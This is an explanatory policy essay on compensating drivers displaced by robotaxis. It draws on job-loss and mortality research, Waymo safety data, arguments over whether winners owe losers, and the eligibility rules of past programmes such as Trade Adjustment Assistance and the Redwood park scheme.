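# Compensating workers displaced by automation that is justified on safety grounds

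## What displaced workers lose, and what a compensation scheme consists of

A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver. When a company brings a fleet of them into a city, someone who drives there full time will probably get fewer trips and earn less each week, and may eventually have to stop driving for a living. Displacement means losing a job, or much of the income from one's work, because nobody wants the work any longer and not because of one's own conduct. The companies that run robotaxis defend them mainly as a way to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. Automation is safety-justified when safety is the main public argument for replacing human work with machines. Compensation means passing some of the benefit to the people whose work disappears.

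Governments and industries have tried compensation schemes before, for coal miners, dockworkers, owners of taxi licences and factory workers who lost jobs to imports. Most of the evidence on whom such schemes reach and whether workers accept them comes from these cases, though none matches the robotaxi exactly.

### What job loss costs

The best-known estimate of displaced workers' earnings losses comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used the quarterly earnings that firms reported to the state between 1974 and 1986. It compared workers who kept their jobs throughout with workers who had spent at least six years at one firm and left after 1979, at a time when the firm's workforce had shrunk by 30 percent or more. Few of those who left had quit or been fired for poor work.

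They defined the loss as the gap between what displaced workers earned and what the same people would have earned had the trouble at their firm never come. The group that left in the last quarter of 1981 shows the arithmetic. By 1986 these workers earned $2,108 a year less than in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars. Workers who had kept their jobs earned $3,095 more. The estimated loss is the difference between the two changes:

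−$2,108 − $3,095 = −$5,203 a year

A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed more than half of the loss. Among all workers displaced from 1980 to 1986, earnings fell short of the expected level by 40 percent of old pay in the first year and 27 percent in the fifth, with little sign of recovery after the third. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the gap lasted until age 65, its present value would be roughly $80,000 for workers who had earned about $24,000 a year. Unemployment could explain at most about a quarter of that sum, because virtually everyone had found stable work within a year and a half of losing their job, and losses up to that point came to about $20,000. The rest came from lower pay, most of it in new jobs.

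Some of this is particular to the place and time. Workers who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh during the slump of 1982 still had earnings losses of 34 percent in the fifth year, compared with 19 percent for those who lost theirs in Philadelphia's healthier market of 1985. But the sample excludes about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their jobs, because they never again had earnings in the state's records. Including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

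A bigger difficulty in applying these findings to drivers is that the workers studied were long-serving employees, who made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally. *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2023) covers more than 230,000 full-time workers earning $15 an hour or less, among them cooks, janitors and drivers. It compares those whose firm suddenly shrank with similar workers whose firm did not. Six years later, the workers who had lost their jobs earned 13 percent less, and their cumulative loss came to more than $40,000, or about 130 percent of a year's pay. Many economists had expected the loss to be small, because they thought another job at similar pay would be easy to find. The workers' hourly wage had little room to fall, but they lost income by working fewer weeks and hours, or not at all.

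That 13 percent is probably a better guide for a taxi company's employee than the Pennsylvania figure. Neither study helps much with self-employed drivers, including many who drive for ride-hailing apps, because both rely on wages reported by firms. Official statistics also leave out these drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) counts 3.3 million American workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years, 66 percent of whom had work again by January 2026. That count covers only wage and salary workers, so it would not include a self-employed driver who lost an entire income to a robotaxi fleet.

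Losses also vary widely around the average. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) followed workers from every firm that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005, and built a separate comparison for each worker instead of one for the group. The most common loss over five years was only about three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers gained. A minority had catastrophic losses, which pull the average up to the level that earlier studies reported. Age, schooling and occupation did little to predict which workers would fall into which group, even among people doing the same job at the same firm. Losses appear more predictable in Swedish data. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* traces a substantial part of the variation between workplaces to industry and local labour market,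 and finds the largest losses among people who were already vulnerable.

The two German groups do seem to differ in how quickly people settled into something new. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in mass layoffs. Workers with little or no time out of work lost nothing on average, while those with long jobless spells had large and lasting losses. The number of people laid off at once matters too. Swedish employers generally lay off the most recent hires first, and *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) uses this rule to compare workers just on either side of the cut-off. Losses were permanent only in mass layoffs, and people who lost their jobs in smaller rounds recovered fully.

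### Effects on health

Job loss can also shorten lives, which matters especially when automation is justified by saving them. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked Pennsylvania earnings records to federal death records running to 2006. For men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If an increase of that size lasted for life, it would shorten the life expectancy of a man who lost his job at 40 by 1.0 to 1.5 years. Men who lost their jobs after 60 showed almost no lasting effect, perhaps because they would soon receive pensions and public health insurance. Firms may lay off their sickest workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and the result held.

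The percentages make the difference in death rates seem larger than it is in absolute terms. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every thousand displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of the others. That is about fifteen more deaths a year for every ten thousand displaced men, before any adjustment for differences between the groups.

This figure can't be applied directly to drivers. The Pennsylvania layoffs came in a severe recession, in a country where health insurance often depends on the job, and European results are mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found higher mortality for up to four years and a Finnish one that found no increase. The type of work may also matter. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) studied places that the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) exposed to Mexican competition, and then other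 local slumps. Local death rates rose where manufacturing jobs disappeared and fell where other jobs did. Driving is not a manufacturing job, but these death rates cover whole areas, where most people kept their work, so they could fall even if the few who lost their jobs were harmed. In *The Silk Road of Ashes*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026) roughly estimated that mortality rose 7.3 percent among people who lost jobs to NAFTA, far less than the early Pennsylvania numbers. The effect on drivers is unknown, but assuming it is zero would probably understate the harm.

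### Three different aims

Paying displaced workers can serve any of three purposes, and much of the disagreement about whether past schemes worked comes from confusing them.

One purpose of a scheme is to compensate workers for a loss. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts the economist Nicholas Kaldor's classic 1939 argument that a government could tax the people who gain from lower tariffs and pay the people who lose, leaving the country richer and nobody worse off. By this standard, a scheme succeeds if the payment comes close to the loss, whether or not the worker takes another job. Money may not cover the whole loss, however. Leibenluft points to research on the particular harm of having a job, an income and standing in the community and then losing them.

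Public help that moves displaced workers into other jobs is usually called adjustment assistance, and it typically combines training with income support. Its purpose is separate from compensation, and its success is measured by whether people end up employed and what they earn. The two purposes can favour different workers. A 61-year-old driver may have lost as much per year as her 35-year-old colleague, but she will benefit far less from a two-year course, so a programme judged only on employment and earnings would spend its money on the colleague.

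Compensation can also buy consent. Jacobson and colleagues observe that policymakers help workers who lose from freer trade either because they think fairness requires it or because they see no other way to win enough political support. Payment for consent goes to those who can block the change, who may not be the people it hurts most. Unlike a union that can close a harbour, drivers scattered across several apps may have very little bargaining power, however large their losses.

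Jacobson and colleagues raise another reason to measure workers' losses, in the context of environmental rules. When the net benefit of a change is less certain than that of freer trade, those losses should count in deciding whether to make the change, as well as in setting compensation afterwards.

### The parts of a scheme

Whatever its purpose, a scheme has to settle who qualifies, what they get, who pays, how fast the change comes and who decides.

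A programme can decide eligibility in two broad ways. It can require certification, an official finding that a group of workers lost their jobs for the reason the programme covers. Or it can grant presumptive eligibility, treating everyone in a listed occupation, firm or place as qualified without proof of cause in each case. Either way, it needs a date from which to measure losses, and choosing that date is difficult because earnings can fall well before a job ends. In the Pennsylvania records, earnings began to slip about three years before workers left their firms. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, calculated that they would have underestimated the loss by nearly 50 percent if they had used only one year of earlier pay. Any formula based on last year's income would likewise understate the loss of a driver whose takings shrink month by month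 as the robotaxi fleet grows.

The form of payment depends on which loss the scheme is meant to cover. Unemployment benefits stop when a new job starts, but most of the loss comes after that. Wage insurance addresses this later loss by temporarily paying part of the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. A bridge payment gives an older worker an income until the ordinary pension begins. A lump sum is simpler than either, but if the German results hold elsewhere, paying everyone the same amount would give too much to most workers and far too little to the few with ruinous losses.

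The money can come from taxpayers, from the firms that save on labour, or from customers through a levy, which is a charge per ton, container, ride or mile that a law or contract sets aside for a stated purpose. Who should pay is not obvious when automation is justified on safety grounds, because preventing a crash saves money for insurers, hospitals and families, and little of that reaches the company that runs the driverless cars.

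Slowing the pace of job cuts is a form of compensation that is easy to overlook because workers receive no payment. If Cederlöf is right that small layoffs do no permanent harm, spreading the same number of job losses over more years could prevent much of the damage. The gentlest version is attrition, in which a workforce shrinks only through retirements and voluntary departures. But when automation is justified on safety grounds, each year of delay allows whatever deaths the machines would have prevented.

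Finally, somebody has to set these terms and be able to change them. It may be a legislature, a regulator, or an employer and a union negotiating together. Workers have reason to care which, because of the commitment problem: whoever grants a payment may later withdraw it, once the machines are in place and the workers have nothing left to withhold.

### How close the precedents come

Leibenluft describes the losses that adjustment programmes usually address as significant, concentrated and persistent. A full-time driver's losses from robotaxis would be significant and concentrated and, judging by the research on job loss, often persistent. The older cases are similar to robotaxis in these ways but differ in most others.

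| Case | Is it automation? | Is safety the main argument? | What carries over to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import competition | No | No | Wide gains and concentrated losses; the difficulty of proving why a job went |
| Coal closure | No, the work itself ends | In part: climate and health | A public decision, with time to prepare; older workers who need income until a pension |
| Port mechanization | Yes | No, mainly productivity | Machines taking over the work of people one can list; savings that can fund payments |
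| Taxi licence buyouts | No, the new competitors were human drivers | No | The same trade, often under the same regulators |
| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes | The case in question |

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers displaced by import competition, has the longest record. It began in 1962 and lapsed for new applicants in 2022. Although import competition is neither automation nor a safety measure, TAA is useful as evidence of what happens when an agency must decide, group by group, whether a particular cause destroyed a job. The cause is easier to see with robotaxis, because a company usually needs permission to operate and starts in a known city on a known date. However, a driver's income can also drop because more people have started driving.

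The justification for closing coal mines is the closest to that for automating work on safety grounds. A government decides to end an industry to protect the climate and people's lungs, and miners lose their work for a benefit that goes mostly to others. But no machine replaces the miners, so no operator gains new revenue that could be taxed, and public budgets have to pay much of the cost. Miners also tend to be employees with a pension scheme and a known length of service, which makes it much easier to work out what each is due.

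In the ports, machines replaced workers, and employers shared some of the savings in return for freedom to change how the work was done, as under the 1960 agreement on the US Pacific coast. This is the closest precedent for how a robotaxi scheme would work, but drivers have less bargaining power than dockworkers had. Dockworkers had a union and could stop the ships, whereas a robotaxi company needs nothing from the drivers it replaces, so any pressure to pay them has to come from the governments that allow the cars on the road.

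After ride-hailing apps entered the market, governments bought out the owners of taxi licences. These buyouts concern a relevant trade, but they largely compensate for the licence's fall in value rather than for drivers' lost work, and the owner of a licence is often not the driver.

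## How large the safety gain is, and who has a claim on it

Drivers have little power to demand compensation, so their case rests largely on fairness, because they lose their livelihoods to robotaxis that make the public safer. The strength of that case depends partly on how much safer the cars are. Nearly all the usable evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. All operators of driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

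### Crashes and injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its researchers base the estimate on police-reported crashes and traffic counts for the counties where the cars run, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raise the estimate of injury crashes for human drivers, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

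| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an estimate of about 58 for human drivers. Even with so few crashes, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

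Waymo's researchers published the method and earlier results, covering up to 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. An outside check is still valuable because the company is evaluating its own product. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. For crashes that injured or killed someone, the rate was 81 percent lower.

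The two comparisons agree well overall but less well in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' rates work out to 76 percent fewer, and their reduction for crashes of all kinds is only 35 percent. Much of the difference comes from the rates for human drivers, which Waymo puts at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Weighting by location is reasonable, but the estimated gain depends on how it is done.

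Teoh and colleagues also point out that nearly half of the Waymos in their 64 crashes were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which is a benefit but not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen by about as much as injuries.

Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and they come closer to showing who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that claims were 88 percent lower for property damage and 92 percent lower for bodily injury. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent,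 so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on the study, so the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, goes a little too far when it calls Swiss Re's data reliably unbiased in its *Testimony* (2026) on a robotaxi bill in the District of Columbia.

For the question of compensation, the biggest gap in this work is that it compares automated cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, but a robotaxi often replaces a trip with a professional driver. Professional drivers may be safer than average because they are practised and usually sober, or less safe because they work long hours. Waymo says no public data exist to compare its cars with taxis or human ride-hailing across a wide range of crash types.

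### Deaths, and harms outside the crash rate

Deaths are still too rare to measure separately. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. At that rate, about one Waymo vehicle would have been involved in a fatal crash over the company's 50 million miles, and none were. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same record. At 271 million miles the expected number rises to about six, still few enough that two or three chance events could change the conclusion. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths, and reports them only together with serious injuries.

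People have died in crashes involving Waymos since then. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August 2026 and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither account points to an error by the robotaxi, but a fair comparison has to include such deaths, because the figures for human drivers include deaths regardless of who was at fault.

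Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Nearly all of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping where it should not have. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes like that one, in which nothing touched the robotaxi, because police data on human drivers leave them out too.

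Other failures injure nobody, so they don't appear in injury statistics. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began to examine whether a software update had stopped Waymos from passing school buses with their red lights flashing (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update had reached every affected car. Schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), though Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Its recall filing listed no collisions. Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after some drove past closed ramps into construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

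Robotaxis that block emergency crews are probably the more serious problem. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) covers one city's response to several such cases. If a stalled car delays an ambulance, the patient may die even though there was no crash. The crash rate omits this harm and so overstates the total safety gain. The size of the overstatement is unknown because nobody has published a count of these delays to compare with the injuries avoided.

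Another objection is that cities with robotaxis have not become safer. Streetsblog (2026), a news site critical of car traffic, notes that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, although Waymo has operated there since 2020. Robotaxis are far too few for this to count against them. Waymo's total mileage to date is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in one year. But Streetsblog is right that a robotaxi prevents crashes only when it replaces a human-driven trip. At Waymo's reported injury rate, it could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. When someone takes a robotaxi instead of a bus, the trip may replace no human driving, and then it adds a little danger.

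### What a safer mile is worth

Governments value safety in money by asking how much people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation set it at $13.2 million for 2023.

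Road deaths have stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). We assume a rate of 1.25, the middle of that range, and that robotaxis prevent 80 percent of deaths. The 80 percent is a guess based on the reduction in injuries, since nobody has measured the reduction in deaths.

1.25 ÷ 100,000,000 × 0.80 × $13,200,000 = $0.13 a mile

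Even if robotaxis prevented every death, the answer would be under 17 cents. But most of the harm from crashes falls on people who survive them. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe and colleagues, 2023), written for the federal regulator, estimated the full cost of American crashes at $1.37 trillion. That includes medical care, lost work, damaged property and a money value for death, pain and disability. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles in 2019.

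$1.37 trillion ÷ 3.26 trillion miles × 0.80 = $0.34 a mile

That is about 40 cents in 2023 prices. Both results are national averages, and a crowded city has more injury crashes per mile than the country as a whole.

Drivers' pay varies widely, so these figures are only illustrative. If a driver clears $20 an hour after paying for the car and covers 20 miles in that hour, including miles without a passenger, she earns $1 a mile. At $15 an hour, she would earn 75 cents a mile. In either case, the safety gain from a mile of robotaxi driving is worth well under what she would have earned driving it, so it could not fully replace her pay.

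Her loss is smaller than her pay, though, because most people who lose a job find another. The low-wage workers whom Rose and Shem-Tov followed lost a little over $40,000 per person over six years. A full-time driver in the example covers about 40,000 miles a year, so the safety gain from replacing her is worth about $16,000 a year, or $96,000 over six years, which is more than twice the loss. If only deaths are counted, the six-year gain is about $32,000, which is less than the loss.

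The larger figure depends heavily on how much harm professional drivers cause. If they cause half as much per mile as the average driver, replacing one of them saves about 15 cents a mile instead of 40, or $36,000 over six years, which is less than the $40,000 loss. The loss could also be larger than that. Rose and Shem-Tov studied people whose own firm shrank while similar jobs remained elsewhere, but robotaxis may also eliminate the similar jobs a displaced driver would look for.

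Little of the safety gain is money that anyone could pay to a driver. Only $340 billion of the $1.37 trillion is economic costs such as hospital bills, repairs and lost output. Avoiding 80 percent of those costs would save about 10 cents a mile in 2023 prices, and little of that would reach the operator. The rest is the value of not being killed or seriously injured. That is a good reason to allow robotaxis, but people who are spared a crash don't receive that value as money they could share with drivers.

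Compensation therefore has to come partly from saved wages. The operator saves about $1 a mile in driver pay, several times the cash saving from safety. It is uncertain how much of that dollar remains after the cost of sensors, depots and remote staff. In *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy*, Uber (2026) expects driverless cars to make rides cheaper eventually but admits that they have not yet done so. Operators may have little surplus to share in the early years, when drivers start losing income.

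### The argument for owing compensation

The safety gain could be large enough to pay for compensation without anyone owing it to the displaced workers. The argument that someone does owe it has five steps.

1. The public gains when robotaxis replace human drivers.
2. A small group of drivers bears most of the cost.
3. Those drivers took up the work, and often borrowed to do it, relying on rules that allowed them to make a living from it.
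4. The gain is larger than the loss, so the people who gain could make up the drivers' losses and still be better off.
5. People who gain from a public decision should make up the losses that it imposes on a few.

There is strong evidence that the public benefits from fewer injuries, at least where Waymo operates. There is also some evidence that the costs are concentrated. Uber reports that drivers' hourly earnings fell in 2025 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with separate robotaxi services, and that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. Uber has an interest in this account because it wants robotaxi companies to put their cars on its app alongside human drivers. It also reports that 61 percent of its drivers and couriers worldwide work fewer than 20 hours a week, so the heaviest losses will probably fall on the minority who drive full time.

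The argument that drivers relied on the old rules is much stronger for some than for others. A man who has driven a taxi for twenty years, and took out a loan for the car, arranged his life around a trade that the city licensed. The argument is weaker for someone who signed up to an app last spring, and the Institute for Progress notes that many ride-hailing drivers stay only a short time. The arithmetic above supports the claim that the gain exceeds the loss when it uses the full count of crash costs, provided professional drivers are not much safer than everyone else.

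The main dispute is over the principle that the winners should compensate the losers. People who reject this principle usually start from Kaldor's point that the winners from lower tariffs could compensate the losers, although Kaldor himself did not quite reject the principle. He thought that possibility was enough for an economist to call the repeal of Britain's grain tariffs an improvement, even though repeal made landlords poorer. He considered it a political question whether the government should actually compensate the landlords, and thought economists had no special authority to answer it.

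Policymakers who use Kaldor's test often go further and treat possible compensation as sufficient. The usual defence is that governments make many decisions, and if each brings more gain than loss, nearly everybody comes out ahead over time. That is plausible when losses are small and fall on different people each time, but less so for a 61-year-old driver who loses her income, because she may not live long enough for the gains from other policies to make up for it. The German finding that a minority of displaced workers suffer catastrophic losses while many lose little strengthens this objection, since an average gain across society does not compensate that minority.

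Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, makes a more direct case against paying in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argues that a change in the rules is a risk like any other. A business may fail because tastes change, a rival invents something better, or the government bans its product. People who expect to bear such losses will prepare for them. If the government promises to pay whenever it changes a rule, they will prepare less and keep investing in things that a sensible government would soon restrict. Kaplow applies the same reasoning to delays and exemptions for existing businesses, because they also shield people from the change.

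Robotaxis have carried the public in Phoenix since 2020. If a city announced today that it would compensate the drivers they displace, more people might buy cars and start driving just as the work was about to shrink. The Institute for Progress recommends limiting aid to people who were already driving before a past date and earned most of their income that way. This would avoid most of the problem, because nobody could qualify by starting now. Paying today's drivers would still set a precedent, as Kaplow could argue, and encourage workers in other trades to expect the same, but the effect is likely to be weak when the payment covers only part of the loss.

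Kaplow would also leave protection against such risks mainly to private insurance and diversified investments. This suits shareholders much better than drivers, who can't spread their work across many occupations the way investors spread money across companies. No insurer sells ordinary drivers a policy against losing work to robotaxis. Kaplow is right that the lack of private insurance doesn't prove that a government could provide it well, but his argument is weakest for people whose main asset is the ability to do one kind of work.

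Another objection is that a licence allows drivers to sell rides but does not entitle them to keep exposing other people to the risk those rides create. If a safer method appears, the public has no obvious reason to pay drivers to give up the more dangerous one, just as it would be odd to compensate surgeons for having to wash their hands before operating.

The comparison with the surgeon assumes that the displaced driver was doing something wrong, or at least unusually dangerous. The crash data cannot show this, because they describe average motorists, not professionals. The driver's work has not been banned either. She is losing passengers to a competitor, so her case is closer to that of the travel agents and typists who lost their trades to computers and mostly received nothing. Her claim to special treatment has to rest on the government's role in opening public roads to the machines,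 partly to make other people safer. The objection does rule out a right to keep the machines away or to receive her old income for life.

Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the American union for oil, chemical and atomic workers, had already faced this objection in a harder form. He wanted governments to get rid of toxic products, including some that his members made, and he knew that those members would lose their jobs. He argued that they had done work that society wanted, which had often harmed their health, and should not also have to pay for everyone else's protection. He did not claim that they had a right to keep making the products.

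By the early 1990s Mazzocchi was calling for a "Superfund for workers". The original Superfund was a federal programme created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, and he thought a country that would spend so much on contaminated soil could spend something on people. He modelled the help on the GI Bill, which had paid for veterans of the Second World War, including him, to study. Displaced workers would receive an income and tuition for up to four years. Some environmentalists disliked the associations of the word "Superfund", so Mazzocchi's allies renamed the idea "just transition", the phrase that unions and governments now use for coal closures.

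Mazzocchi's reasoning applies to drivers better than his funding method does. Congress financed the original Superfund largely with taxes on oil and chemicals, on the principle that the industries behind the pollution should pay to remove it. A robotaxi company reduces a danger, so a city can't charge it on that principle. The better reason to charge the company is that it keeps the wages drivers used to earn.

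## Deciding who qualifies

Someone has to decide which drivers to compensate, because not every driver whose income falls has lost it to robotaxis. For sixty years, Trade Adjustment Assistance investigated each group of workers that applied to determine whether imports had cost them their jobs, but it missed many workers who had lost jobs to imports. When Congress enlarged a national park in northern California in 1978, it instead compensated almost any local logger or sawmill worker who lost work at a listed firm, whatever the reason. That programme paid many people whom the park had not harmed.

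### How TAA tested for cause

Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Workers did not qualify if their factory closed only because foreign goods had become cheaper to make. The US Tariff Commission, which judged the petitions, interpreted this strict wording narrowly. Workers filed 26 petitions in about the first six years, and the commission did not approve one until November 1969. Leibenluft also blames the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses, which seem to have neglected the programme.

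In 1974 Congress dropped the link to trade agreements and required only that imports "contribute importantly" to the layoffs. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Relating to the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (1979), more than 425,000 workers were certified in fiscal years 1975 to 1978.

The process still had many steps. After a layoff, a group of workers or their union petitioned the Labor Department. Its investigators had to establish that a significant number of people at the firm had lost their jobs or were about to, that sales or production had fallen, and that competing imports had contributed importantly to both. If so, the department certified the group. Each worker then had to enroll with a state agency, which checked her work history and calculated what she was due. To receive cash, she had to have worked in the affected job for a single employer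 for at least 26 of the previous 52 weeks. The Congressional Research Service (2022) describes the same sequence of group petition and individual claim in the programme's final years.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed workers to estimate how long each step took, and published the results in *Restricting Trade Act Benefits to Import-Affected Workers Who Cannot Find a Job* (1980).

| Step | Who had to act | Average days |
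|---|---|---|
| Layoff to petition | Workers or their union | 221 |
| Petition to certification | Labor Department | 112 |
| Certification to individual claim | Each worker | 87 |
| Claim to first payment | State agency | 68 |
| Layoff to first payment | | 488 |

In *Unemployment Compensation, Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance*, Ahart (1980) told a House subcommittee on the GAO's behalf that 71 percent of workers receiving Trade Act assistance were back in a job when their first cheque arrived. The payment replaced some of their lost wages, but it came too late to help with rent while they were looking for work.

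The Labor Department replied that it had since become faster and was completing at least 80 percent of investigations within the 60-day legal limit. It added that nearly two thirds of the delay came from workers, who were slow to petition and then to claim. That is true, but many of them had not known that the programme existed. GAO estimated that only 37 percent first heard of it from a union and 22 percent from their employer, and a self-employed driver usually has neither.

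Deciding what had caused a layoff was a harder problem, and faster investigations would not have solved it. Ahart noted that jobs often disappear for several reasons at once, such as a recession, bad management, an outdated factory and foreign competition. Two reasonable investigators could disagree about whether imports had contributed "importantly" to the same firm's layoffs. Leibenluft cites a 2018 study by the economist Benjamin Hyman, who found that some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

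A standard this loose also let an administration tighten the programme without changing the test. The approval rate rose from 65 percent in the late 1970s to 81 percent in 1980, when nearly 700,000 workers gained approval. It fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after President Reagan took office. Congress also cut the payments in 1981, but smaller payments don't affect whether imports caused a layoff. Some of the later petitions may have been weaker, though probably not by enough to explain such a large fall in one year. Far fewer workers then applied, and one expert suspected that many believed the programme had been abolished.

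### How many workers TAA reached

The programme's coverage was poor even in calmer years. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, or about 390,000 in total, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. These figures do not give an exact coverage rate, because the periods differ and TAA also covered workers who lost jobs to imports from other countries, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

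Part of the reason is that nobody investigated a layoff unless somebody petitioned. Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a think tank, told Congress in 2021 that a union, a local government agency or at least three workers had to file a petition for each site or unit. Investigations took 61 days on average. He noted that manufacturing lost 582,000 jobs in 2020, while the number of workers who successfully petitioned rose by only 22,000. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those losses were caused by the pandemic, which TAA was never meant to cover.

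The U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to accept new petitions or decide old ones since Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed on 1 July 2022, although workers who were already certified could keep their benefits. Pending petitions rose from 28 on that day to 995, covering 150,058 workers, by December 2024, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Some of those workers would not have qualified, but the department cannot identify them without deciding their petitions.

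### The Redwood programme

The Redwood Employee Protection Program began with a public decision much like a city's decision to admit robotaxis. In March 1978, Congress added 48,000 acres to Redwood National Park to protect ancient trees from the effects of nearby logging. Loggers and mill workers would lose jobs because of the expansion.

In *Public Law 95-250* (1978), Congress replaced the investigation of cause with a list of firms and a set of dates. The list covered three kinds of employer:

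- logging companies that owned at least 3 percent of the acreage in question;
- local mills that belonged to those companies or had bought at least 15 percent of their wood from them in 1977;
- contractors that had done at least 15 percent of their 1977 work in the area or directly for it.

A worker at one of these firms qualified if she had seniority under a union contract and a year's service, or if she had worked at least 1,000 hours between January 1977 and the day the law took effect. If she was laid off between 31 May 1977 and 30 September 1980, the layoff was "conclusively presumed" to result from the park. Officials could not refuse her even if they could prove another cause, such as snow closing the logging road. They could generally turn her down only for something that would also have disqualified her from ordinary unemployment benefits, such as misconduct.

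Many more people qualified than Congress had expected. *Watershed Restoration, Jobs-in-the-Woods, and Community Assistance* (DeForest 1999) lists six forecasts from the year before the law passed, which put the direct loss at between about 700 and 1,330 jobs. By September 1979, officials had found 1,735 workers eligible, which the GAO calculated was about 88 percent above the original estimate. Congress had authorized $25 million. According to the GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1993), the program eventually helped 3,500 of 5,867 applicants, at a total cost of about $104 million.

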